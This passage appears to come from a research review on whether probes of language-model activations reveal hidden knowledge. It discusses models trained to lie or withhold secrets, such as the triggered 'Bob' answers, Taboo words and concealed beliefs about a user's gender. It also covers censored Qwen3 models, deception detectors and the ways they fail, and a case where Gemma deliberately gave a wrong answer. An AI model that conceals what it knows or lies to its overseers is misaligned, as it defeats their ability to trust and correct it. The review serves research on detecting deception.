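In both tasks, the model judges a candidate. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how people use them, and tried to predict from the activations which conclusions were correct. For comparison, they used ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

With labels from a rough keyword rule, the visible features reached an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe reached 0.856. Two stronger language models then labelled the answers, agreeing at least 99% of the time. With a strict definition of correctness, the visible features reached 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Adding the probe to the visible features didn't help. The models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so anyone could see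 that something was wrong. The keyword rule had also marked far too many answers correct, 15.7% compared with 5.5% under the stricter labels.

Probes on activations from just before the answer did no better. Four features related to difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new structures better than any of these probes. Villuri and colleagues argue that an experiment of this kind can't demonstrate a hidden verdict in the activations, because the visible text and the difficulty of the question explain the probe's success. They don't conclude that the activations contain no such verdict.

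Kirin had a similar problem with Horizon Logic, using Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. An early test read the activations just before the line headed "FINAL ANSWER". But 56% of the usable responses had stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may only have been checking a written answer. Kirin then limited the test to the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet given an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the words it was writing. On another 1,164 questions, combining that confidence with simple features of the question worked about as well as the probe.

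Kirin compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question to remove the effect of difficulty. The probe scored the correct response higher 74% of the time, though the test had only 73 pairs. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well. The early reasoning therefore seems to contain signs of success or failure, but much of this information is visible in the text.

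### Arguments in invented words

Villuri and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, on synthetic English about real subjects. What a model has learned about thunderclouds and bank loans may influence its judgment, and invented words remove most of this influence. The lempus and the tumpus come from PrOntoQA, a collection of generated reasoning questions from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022). One question gives a long list of statements such as "Every vumpus is a numpus" and asks whether Alex is hot. The early OpenAI model InstructGPT correctly worked out that Alex is a dumpus, but then overlooked the statement that no dumpus is hot, followed another branch and concluded that Alex is feisty. So even with invented words, a model can answer wrongly because it made a mistake in working out the answer, as in arithmetic.

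PrOntoQA also has a version with real words and false statements. In an example from *How to think step-by-step* (2024), vertebrates are carnivores, carnivores are spicy, and Rex is a vertebrate, so Rex is spicy. Comparing a probe's scores on the two versions would show how much the model's existing beliefs interfere.

Foils in invented words need the same care as any others. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes a hierarchy of 110 invented categories in which each wrong answer is true of something else. If gruds are rony and telk are zept, then "gruds are zept" is a good foil, because "zept" is as familiar from the data as "rony". The grid walk uses the same principle. A dictionary check would remove any invented words that happen to be real. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) describes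 5,000 words made by joining common English syllables, a few of which turned out to be real words.

Chen covers all 256 forms of the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion that relate three terms, as in "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P". Each form appears in four wordings, from ordinary nouns to random strings such as "All qxj are zmd". Since 24 of the forms are valid, a model that called every form invalid would be right 91% of the time. A test of hidden knowledge would therefore need to balance valid and invalid syllogisms.

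Chen also trained short sequences of vectors that made models reverse judgments they had got right when the vectors were placed before the prompt. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, these reversed 72% to 90% of the targeted judgments when the wording or prompt changed. Their main effect was a general preference for one answer, much like Qwen3-0.6B's preference for YES. Researchers can use such vectors to create wrong answers to questions that the model can demonstrably answer.

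Even an exact label depends on the choice of logic. From "All unicorns are hairy animals", traditional logic allows the conclusion that some unicorns are hairy animals, because it assumes that unicorns exist. Modern logic does not assume this, so the conclusion is invalid. Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested models on the 24 forms that are valid in traditional logic, of which only 15 are valid in modern logic. GPT-5 scored 100% by the modern standard. In English, Qwen3-0.6B scored 100% by the traditional standard and 62.5% by the modern one. Zang and colleagues interpret high traditional scores in small Qwen models as a preference for traditional logic. However, a model that accepted every conclusion would get the same two scores, since 15 of 24 is 62.5%, and Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES to every item in Villuri and colleagues' task.

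### Following from the premises and being true

The main objection to logic as a test domain is that a valid conclusion can be false. Suppose the premises are that the SmartVault's camera shows the diamond and that the camera is reliable. It follows that the diamond is in the vault. A probe for validity would classify this conclusion as valid even if the model represented that someone had tampered with the camera. The owner needs to know what the model treats as true, which may be a different property from validity.

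Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested how far models separate the two. Their 1,280 syllogisms include valid arguments with false conclusions, such as "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, therefore some dogs are cats". Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, judged validity with these accuracies:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
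|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues then found one direction in the activations for "valid" and another for "plausible". They derived these directions from the models' own answers instead of the correct labels, so the directions show what the models treat as valid or plausible. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity between the directions was 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Directions for two unrelated judgments were much less similar to the validity direction. Pushing the activations along the plausibility direction changed the models' judgments of validity, and pushing them along the validity direction changed their judgments of plausibility. Written reasoning greatly reduced the errors in the table but did not significantly change the similarity between the directions.

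Because of this overlap, a probe that separates valid from invalid conclusions about real subjects may be detecting plausibility rather than validity, as the high scores without premises suggest. Using invented words rules this out, but it also leaves the model with no belief about the conclusion except what it gets from the premises.

Probes trained to detect truth don't separate the two properties cleanly either. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before a statement and measured how the probe's output changed. In Llama 2 7B, relevant premises moved the output in the right direction on average. But when they trained the probe on statements without premises, unrelated premises or random characters often moved the output about as far. Training with premises reduced this effect to roughly 0.4 to 0.8 times that of a relevant premise.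 These are old, small models, but the control is easy to repeat. If a probe detects whether a conclusion follows, removing a necessary premise should change its classification, while removing an irrelevant one should not.

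## Models made or found to withhold what they know

An exact answer key can show that a model's answer is wrong, but not whether the model knew the right one. In the experiments with sums, programs and logic puzzles, wrong answers mostly had an explanation other than hidden knowledge, such as a calculation error or a preference for one answer word. Some researchers therefore want both a verifiable domain and a model that they already know has the answer and withholds it. If a probe then finds nothing, they can attribute the failure to the probe rather than to the model's lack of knowledge.

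Researchers can train a model to withhold answers, creating a *model organism* (a model deliberately given some behaviour for study). They can also look for a released model that already withholds something.

### Alice and Bob

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues set out the basic design for trained models. They assembled 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and wrote two answer keys for each set, one correct and one consistently wrong. They then trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each gives the answer from the correct key when the prompt contains "Alice" and the answer from the wrong key when it contains "Bob".

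The wrong keys follow rules that a person might mistakenly use:

| Question | When Bob's answer is "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's largest city. |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | It lies east of Greenwich. |
| Did this person write this book? | The first name is right. |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words. |
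| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one. |

For 347 + 286, the true sum is 633, so Bob accepts 733. The researchers also made false results that neither character accepts, by changing a random digit in one of these two numbers:

| Statement | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 347 + 286 = 633 | True | False |
| 347 + 286 = 733 | False | True |
| 347 + 286 = 638 | False | False |
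| 347 + 286 = 753 | False | False |

Only the top two rows can show what a probe has learned. If the prompt names Bob, a probe that tracks the truth scores 633 above 733, and a probe that predicts the output does the reverse. (As a foil, 733 is easy to reject by rough size alone.)

### From easy questions to hard ones

In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. This simulates an overseer who can check only easy questions and a model that gives false answers to the hard ones.

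To score the probes, the researchers measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour each one closed. They call this the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{weak}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{weak}}}$$

The weak score measures how often a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts matches the truth. It is roughly what an overseer would get by believing Bob. The ceiling comes from a probe trained with correct answers on Alice's prompts. Averaged over the datasets, the weak score was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe, trained with labels on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them (calculated from unrounded scores). When the researchers used the same method but trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested on Bob's, the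 probe recovered 89% of the gap.

The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best score on the kind of question it was trained on, a rule that requires no labels for Bob's prompts.

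Methods that need no labels did much worse. The researchers tested CCS and a related method that finds the main direction in which the two halves of contrast pairs differ. Both recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the examples, including Bob's hard ones, CCS recovered only 15% and the related method 36%.

CCS was also sensitive to question format. On Mistral 7B, its recovery fell from 67% to about zero when the questions came in ten or more formats, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%. The label-free methods did have an advantage, as they rarely learned to predict the model's output. A label-free probe that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones too, whereas a labelled probe's success on the easy questions was a much less reliable sign of success on the hard ones.

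Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when the model was answering as Bob, without recovering the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was lower, at 0.75 to 0.90, on the three datasets where the models behaved much the same for both names, so the method was probably detecting more than the name.

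### What the datasets show about choosing a domain

The averages conceal large differences between datasets. These are the results for the best method on Bob's hard questions:

| Dataset | Weak score | Ceiling | Gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 75% |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 49% |
| Hemisphere | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 92% |
| Contradiction between sentences | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 86% |
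| Sentiment of reviews | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 92% |
| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 73% |
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.04 | −103% |
| Authors | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 | −276% |

The capitals and authors datasets are almost useless for this purpose. Mallen and colleagues found that the models had trouble learning Bob's errors on them, so the weak score is about as high as the ceiling. Recovery is calculated by dividing by the gap between these two scores, and such a small gap produces extreme percentages. A recovery of −103% on capitals corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, which would be respectable on another dataset. On authors, the ceiling is also low. The hard questions concern books with few reader ratings, and the models apparently knew little about who wrote them, even when answering as Alice.

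Modular addition has a different problem: the models could barely do it, with a ceiling of 0.60. The task is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The 73% recovery corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.57, even though the percentage is close to the result for squaring. The share recovered is therefore hard to interpret without the two scores that define the gap.

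How well a dataset worked depended on whether the model knew the right answers and whether it had learned a wrong rule that often gives different answers. These results don't show that any one domain is better as a whole. Two of the geographical datasets drew on the same collection of cities, but one worked well and the other failed.

Bob's rule also affects what recovering the truth shows. A model has to get close to the true sum to accept 733 and reject 753, so the truth is probably in its activations because Bob's answer depends on it. Bob's rule for hemispheres needs only a city's longitude, and his rule for contradictions depends only on words such as "not", so a model could follow either without working out the right answer. The high recovery on these two datasets is therefore better evidence that models represent the truth even when their output doesn't require it.

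### What a probe trained on Alice has learned

A probe trained only on Alice's prompts may have learned to predict the output instead of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly such a probe can mislead. In its experiment, the prompt tells the model whether an "access flag" is 0 or 1, then an ally or a rival asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained on this game gave every rival in the test a false answer.

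A probe trained only on ally prompts scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't mean the model had stopped representing the truth. The first probe had ranked the rival prompts almost perfectly by the answer the model was supposed to give, with an AUROC of 0.994. With only two possible answers, its AUROCs for the truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1.

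In earlier layers, ally-trained probes did track the truth, consistent with Mallen and colleagues' results. However, testing a probe on more truthful examples may not show whether it tracks the truth. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every ally example correctly, but on the same rival examples one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Jayabahu's remedy, adding labelled rival prompts to the training data, is only partly practical, because someone overseeing a model that has not yet been caught lying may have no such examples. The second probe also trained on about twice as many examples, so the added variety may not explain all of the improvement. Since the prompt states the flag's value, the probe may have detected a copy of the input. When a model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of prompt still detected it, but only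 in deeper layers, and none of the models in that version lied reliably.

### Secrets planted by researchers

A quirky model gives the wrong answer to a question with two options. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied models that keep a particular piece of information to themselves while making use of it:

| Model | What it withholds | How the researchers checked that it had the secret |
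|---|---|---|
| Taboo | a word, such as "gold", for which it gives hints | They asked for hints about any word and recorded which word it chose. |
| Side constraint | an instruction in the prompt, written in a code called Base64 | They tested whether it followed new coded instructions. |
| User gender | whether the user is male or female | They gave it questions with two options, where the better one depended on gender. |

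The researchers know the correct answers because they chose the secrets. The checks show whether the model uses what it denies knowing. On these checks, the trained models did far better than the original models, and about as well as the original models did when the secret was in their prompt.

A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret using various tools. When the questions asked for the secret directly, the best methods used only the models' inputs and outputs, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. Tools that translate activations into words helped less, though in most settings they improved on guessing from the answer alone. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, so the secret is absent from the activations at that moment. Similarly, a model that replies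 "NO" to every sum may never do the addition.

The internal tools did much better on the Taboo model in an earlier version of the study, but the researchers later judged that result unrealistic because their narrow training had biased the model's activations towards the secret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly trained models, including some with secret words. They compared each model's activations on the first few words of unrelated web text before and after training. An automated investigator given these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. More varied training removed most of the traces, but the researchers can't rule out others. A tool that finds the word "gold" in a model's activations on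 an unrelated sentence has found a trace of the training, which a naturally acquired secret might not leave.

### Facts that released models censor

Some released models already withhold facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. The models often refuse, change the subject or make false statements when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know more than they usually reveal.

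The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for testing. No answer key existed, so they had an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer each question 20 times and split its answers into single facts. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times and that another model confirmed, which left more than 1,500. For a question about symbols of remembrance for Tiananmen, the facts include candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of "Tank Man".

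This answer key is less certain than a calculated sum or a planted secret, because it contains whatever two other models agree on. It also doesn't show that the censored model knows each fact. When the researchers combined ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen3 model's answers contained 26% of the facts, compared with 73% under the most effective method for drawing out facts. None of the methods used material about the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from the model itself. The model may be withholding the remaining 27% of the facts, or it may never have learned them.

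Casademunt and colleagues then compared ways of detecting the untruthful answers. They left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed. The simplest method was to show the censored model its own answer, as though another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the model whether it had just said anything inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

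The researchers also trained linear probes on statements unrelated to the censored topics, presenting each statement once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes did nearly as well as the model's own verdict for the smaller model, but worse for Qwen3-32B. Their main advantage was that they needed less compute, since the model doesn't have to write another response.

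The best method here didn't need the model's internal states. The model withheld the truth when asked about Tiananmen but revealed it when asked to grade an answer, so most of what it withheld doesn't count as hidden knowledge. A researcher who compared the probe only with the model's original answers would have missed this.

### Whether the model believes what it denies

The main objection to using models trained to withhold knowledge is that they may do so only out of habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish strategic deception from simpler forms. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever it sees a particular name may be responding automatically, like the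 opossum. A detector that works on such a model might not work on one that plans its lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough clear examples of planned lies to find out.

They also point out that the trigger might change which answer the model treats as right. This applies to some of Mallen and colleagues' prompts, which ask questions such as "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" Sydney lies east of Greenwich, so by Bob's rule the answer is "Yes". That answer is true as a report of Bob's opinion, so the model has learned what Bob thinks and isn't concealing anything about Sydney. The arithmetic prompts avoid this wording by stating a sum and putting the name before the answer.

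Training can also replace a belief instead of teaching the model to hide it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that, in models trained to accept false facts, standard truth probes often classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the corresponding real facts as false. Probes designed to separate implanted facts from genuine ones usually succeeded, but failed on the most plausible falsehoods. When training has replaced a belief, an answer key based on the real world would penalize a probe that correctly reads the new belief.

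*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, AISI, 2026) surveyed seven families of trained models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. One earlier model was supposed to secretly believe that its user was female. The researchers tested it on new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, and it treated the user as male 23% of the time. They therefore created 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One of these models translates a user's sentence about going to the bakery into French with feminine endings, but when asked, it says it has no information about the user's gender.

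Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on these models with the same detectors on untrained versions that had instructions to lie. In the instructed test, the models lied about trivia that they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. These are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
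|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, although its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance. The researchers had set its cutoff to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, and that cutoff evidently worked poorly on the trained models. Part of the fall in balanced accuracy is therefore due to a misplaced threshold, like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to every logic question, and the rest is due to a real loss of signal.

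This kind of lie was difficult for the first probe even without training. The probe was again close to guessing when the researchers instructed untrained models to hide the user's gender. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" still reached 0.85 on these models, so its decline on the trained versions probably came from training.

On the trained models, the best method was a language model that read their written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this method an advantage. This problem is hard to avoid, because researchers can prove that a model holds a belief it denies only if some method reveals that belief.

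### The case for a known gap

Researchers who use trained models can reply that without them, nobody can tell whether a probe failed because it is poor or because the model lacks the answer. With a quirky model, Alice's answers show what the model can do, and Bob's answers are wrong by design. Natural cases lack this control, and Smith and colleagues expect them to be at least as hard to label. In one test they describe, Gemma 3 27B had to answer a question with a single letter after the user had announced a plan to build a biological weapon. The model often gave a wrong letter, which looked like deception, and then explained that it had done so deliberately.

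*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for a test model: it withholds answers only where its overseer would fail to find them, it keeps withholding them when people try to extract them, and it can be shown to still have the knowledge. The quirky models were not built to meet the first two, since their errors depend on the name Bob being in the prompt and nobody trained them to resist questioning.

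Some researchers don't accept that a test model must withhold anything. Gekhman and colleagues studied ordinary models, which avoids an artificial habit of withholding. However, asking better questions could shrink the gap they found between what the models know and what they say. Changing the question can make a large difference, as it does with the censored Qwen3 models.

The objection about shallow habits matters most for claims about lying. Hidden knowledge requires only that the activations reveal more than the output, whatever the reason. Mallen and colleagues could check this because they had the correct answers to Bob's questions. A probe trained with those answers on Bob's prompts reached 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice. The activations therefore contained information about the correct answers, and CCS missed most of it when it trained on all the examples.

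A probe's success on Bob is weaker evidence than its failure, because his habit may leave the truth unusually easy to recover. The censored models allow a harder test of the same probe, on facts that a developer suppressed for its own reasons. In that test, the probe should have to outperform both the model's answers and its own judgment of those answers.

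## Does a probe read knowledge, or the wording and difficulty of the question?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 trivia questions, and a probe on its activations predicts which answers are right with an AUROC of 0.85. The activations may record what the model knows, but the probe could also be responding to the wording of the questions, to some questions being hard for every model, or to a confidence level that the output already shows. It could also have learned the task itself from its training labels. Using exact labels, or a model known to be withholding answers, doesn't rule out these explanations.

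Each explanation needs its own control:

| Other source of a high score | Control | Result if this source explains the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Train a classifier on the text alone | The classifier does as well as the probe |
| Difficulty | Train the same kind of probe on another model's activations | The other model's activations work equally well |
| Visible confidence | Predict from the output first, then add the activations | The activations add nothing |
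| Power of the probe | Train the probe on arbitrary labels | The probe learns those too |

The logic probe that judged conclusions without their premises was a wording control of this kind.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe score is hard to interpret without knowing what simpler methods achieve and what the best possible method could achieve. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with two reference points: the floor, reached from simple inputs alone, and the *ceiling*, the best score that the full input allows. The *headroom* is the difference between them. Garg then calculates the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

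$$U=\frac{S_{\text{probe}}-S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}}-S_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg's measure uses the same arithmetic as Mallen and colleagues' performance gap recovered, but with different reference points. Mallen and colleagues' lower reference point was the score from believing Bob, whereas Garg's is the score achieved without looking inside the model.

A numerical example comes from scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. Garg trained probes to predict a statistic that depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells, but also on sequencing depth, which is roughly how many molecules the instrument counted in each cell. The scores are *R*², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for:

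| Dataset | Floor (depth alone) | Probe | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 57% |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 52% |

For the first dataset, the probe recovers (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.57 of the headroom. It recovers nearly the same share in both datasets, although its raw scores make it look much better on the first.

Headroom can disappear because the floor is too high or the ceiling is too low. The floor is too high when simple inputs are almost enough to determine the answer, as in a set of sums whose false results are all far too large. The ceiling is too low when even the full input isn't enough, as with a program that prints a random number. In either case, researchers can learn almost nothing about the model from a probe's score.

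The ceiling matters most when researchers move a probe to new data. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, a task for which the exact ceiling is known. On new data with noisier studies, the probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about the target, not because the network's internal representation had become worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the gap between them that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%.

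For language models, Garg could not estimate the ceiling, because judging a statement about the world takes knowledge from outside the text. Garg set it to 1, which can only lower the share recovered. A weak text classifier has the opposite effect, because it sets the floor too low and so raises the share. The choice of classifier mattered for Kirin's probe on the first 48 tokens of a response. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier using word frequencies, but a fine-tuned language model did about as well as the probe.

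### Truth directions and the wording of statements

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported truth directions in Llama 2 that worked even on kinds of statement absent from the training data. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of words and characters from the same statements. These classifiers did little better than guessing on most of the datasets, with 46% accuracy on which country a city is in, but they reached 99% on comparisons such as "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-four". A classifier can learn, for example, that such a statement is probably true if it ends in a low number. A high score for a probe trained and tested on these comparisons is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

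Wording learned from one dataset rarely helps on a different one, so transfer makes a better test. These are the accuracies of the text classifiers and of the original probes, with 0.50 for guessing:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
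| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probes recovered 94% of the headroom on translations. Cues about numbers are useless for judging whether "gato" means "cat", so wording can't explain this result.

The transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" failed even though the statements are much more alike. The text classifier was wrong about every "smaller than" statement, because a high first number suggests that a "larger than" statement is true but a "smaller than" statement is false. The probe on the smaller model was wrong 93% of the time, so it had probably learned much the same cue. The probe on the larger model was barely better than guessing. Garg doesn't calculate a share of the headroom when the floor is this far below chance.

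Training on both kinds of comparison together prevents this failure, because no simple cue about the size of the numbers works for both. Likewise, a probe trained on affirmative statements also needs negated ones, and a probe trained on sums whose false answers are too large also needs sums whose false answers are too small.

Garg reached mixed verdicts on other well-known probes. Probes on Llama 2's activations predicted the coordinates of places around the world from their names with an *R*² of up to 0.91, well above the 0.61 achieved from spelling alone. For places in New York City, predictions from spelling reached 0.33, while the probes on two sizes of the model reached 0.22 and 0.36. The boroughs and numbers in some place names could explain that whole result.

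A text classifier predicted users' gender with 92% accuracy and the original probe with 94%, a difference within the margin of error. Language models had written the conversations while playing users of a given gender, so the text contained many clues to gender. A test of whether a model conceals what it knows about a user's gender needs conversations without such clues.

Researchers can also miss information by labelling it in unsuitable terms. In the board game Othello, players flip each other's discs, so tracking the board takes more than remembering who placed each disc. A classifier that used the placements but ignored the flips reached 80% accuracy. On a model trained on Othello games, a linear probe reached only 74% when squares were labelled "black", "white" or "empty", but 99% when they were labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

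### A model's own states and another model's

A text classifier is a poor control for difficulty, because it may take a capable reader, such as another language model, to see that a question is hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answer factual recall questions from the Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA datasets and mathematical problems from MATH and GSM1K.

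A *self-probe* uses a model's own activations at the end of the question to predict whether that model's answer will be right. A *peer probe* makes the same prediction from another model's activations on the same question. For example, a peer probe might use Gemma's activations to predict whether Llama will correctly name a film's director. Gemma can represent how obscure the film is, but not whether Llama has memorised its director. The researchers also tried an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers without answering questions.

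The table gives the AUROC of the self-probe minus that of the best other probe, averaged over layers:

| Dataset | Share of questions on which models agree | Gemma, all | Llama, all | Qwen, all | Gemma, disagreements | Llama, disagreements | Qwen, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 77% | +0.017 | +0.002 | −0.005 | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| TriviaQA | 80% | +0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 |
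| HotpotQA | 83% | +0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| MATH | 72% | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 |
| GSM1K | 82% | −0.025 | −0.014 | −0.011 | −0.035 | +0.012 | −0.060 |

On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probe did slightly better on facts, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best for predicting the other models' success. Gemma's advantage may therefore come from richer activations rather than information about itself.

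Agreement between models can hide a real difference. Suppose Gemma and Llama agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 800 out of 1,000 questions, and a peer probe detects perfectly whether Gemma will be right. The probe will then predict correctly whether Llama will be right on those 800 questions, without any information about Llama's memory, and will be wrong on the other 200.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the models disagreed. They didn't train on the disagreements alone because a peer probe could then always be right by predicting the opposite of Gemma's result. On the disagreements, self-probes had a statistically significant advantage in all nine factual comparisons but none in mathematics.

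The factual advantage is consistent but small. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on TriviaQA was 6.8% of the distance between the best other probe and a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the other probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. The same calculation puts all nine self-probes between roughly 0.50 and 0.58, so they are poor predictors on these questions.

Part of the gap may also come from peer probes doing worse rather than self-probes doing well. Where the models disagree, any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed is misleading about Llama. This can only happen if the activations contain information specific to one model, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much of that information a self-probe can use.

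Ashuach and colleagues found the same pattern when they used small neural networks instead of linear probes. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, which is consistent with the model recalling facts as it processes the question. On mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any layer. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, had an advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka. The GSM1K result is weak evidence because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Each pair disagreed on at least 2,519 MATH problems, so the lack of an advantage there is more informative.

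The researchers also reduced each question to its names and nouns, in sentences of the form "This text discusses ...". Probes on these sentences kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on the factual datasets, and 76% on MATH, where a word such as "eigenvalue" shows that the topic is advanced. On GSM1K they did no better than guessing. Familiarity with the subject therefore accounts for much of what predicts success on factual questions, which is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' use of Wikipedia page views.

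This suggests that factual recall is a better domain than mathematics for finding information specific to one model. Models have memorised different facts, but the difficulty of a mathematical problem is mostly visible in the problem itself. A probe may therefore predict one model's mathematical errors just as well from another model's activations. Sun and colleagues' detectors of wrong sums would be more convincing if they beat a peer probe.

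However, Ashuach and colleagues predicted success from the question alone. They didn't test whether activations contain a particular number or favour one candidate answer, so a self-probe for the carry in a sum might still beat a peer probe.

### What activations add to the visible output

If a model's output already shows that an answer is unreliable, a probe isn't needed to detect it. On the logic task, the output margin alone accounted for most of the probe's apparent success. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured this overlap more widely, using probes that predict how badly a model will guess the next token of a Wikipedia article.

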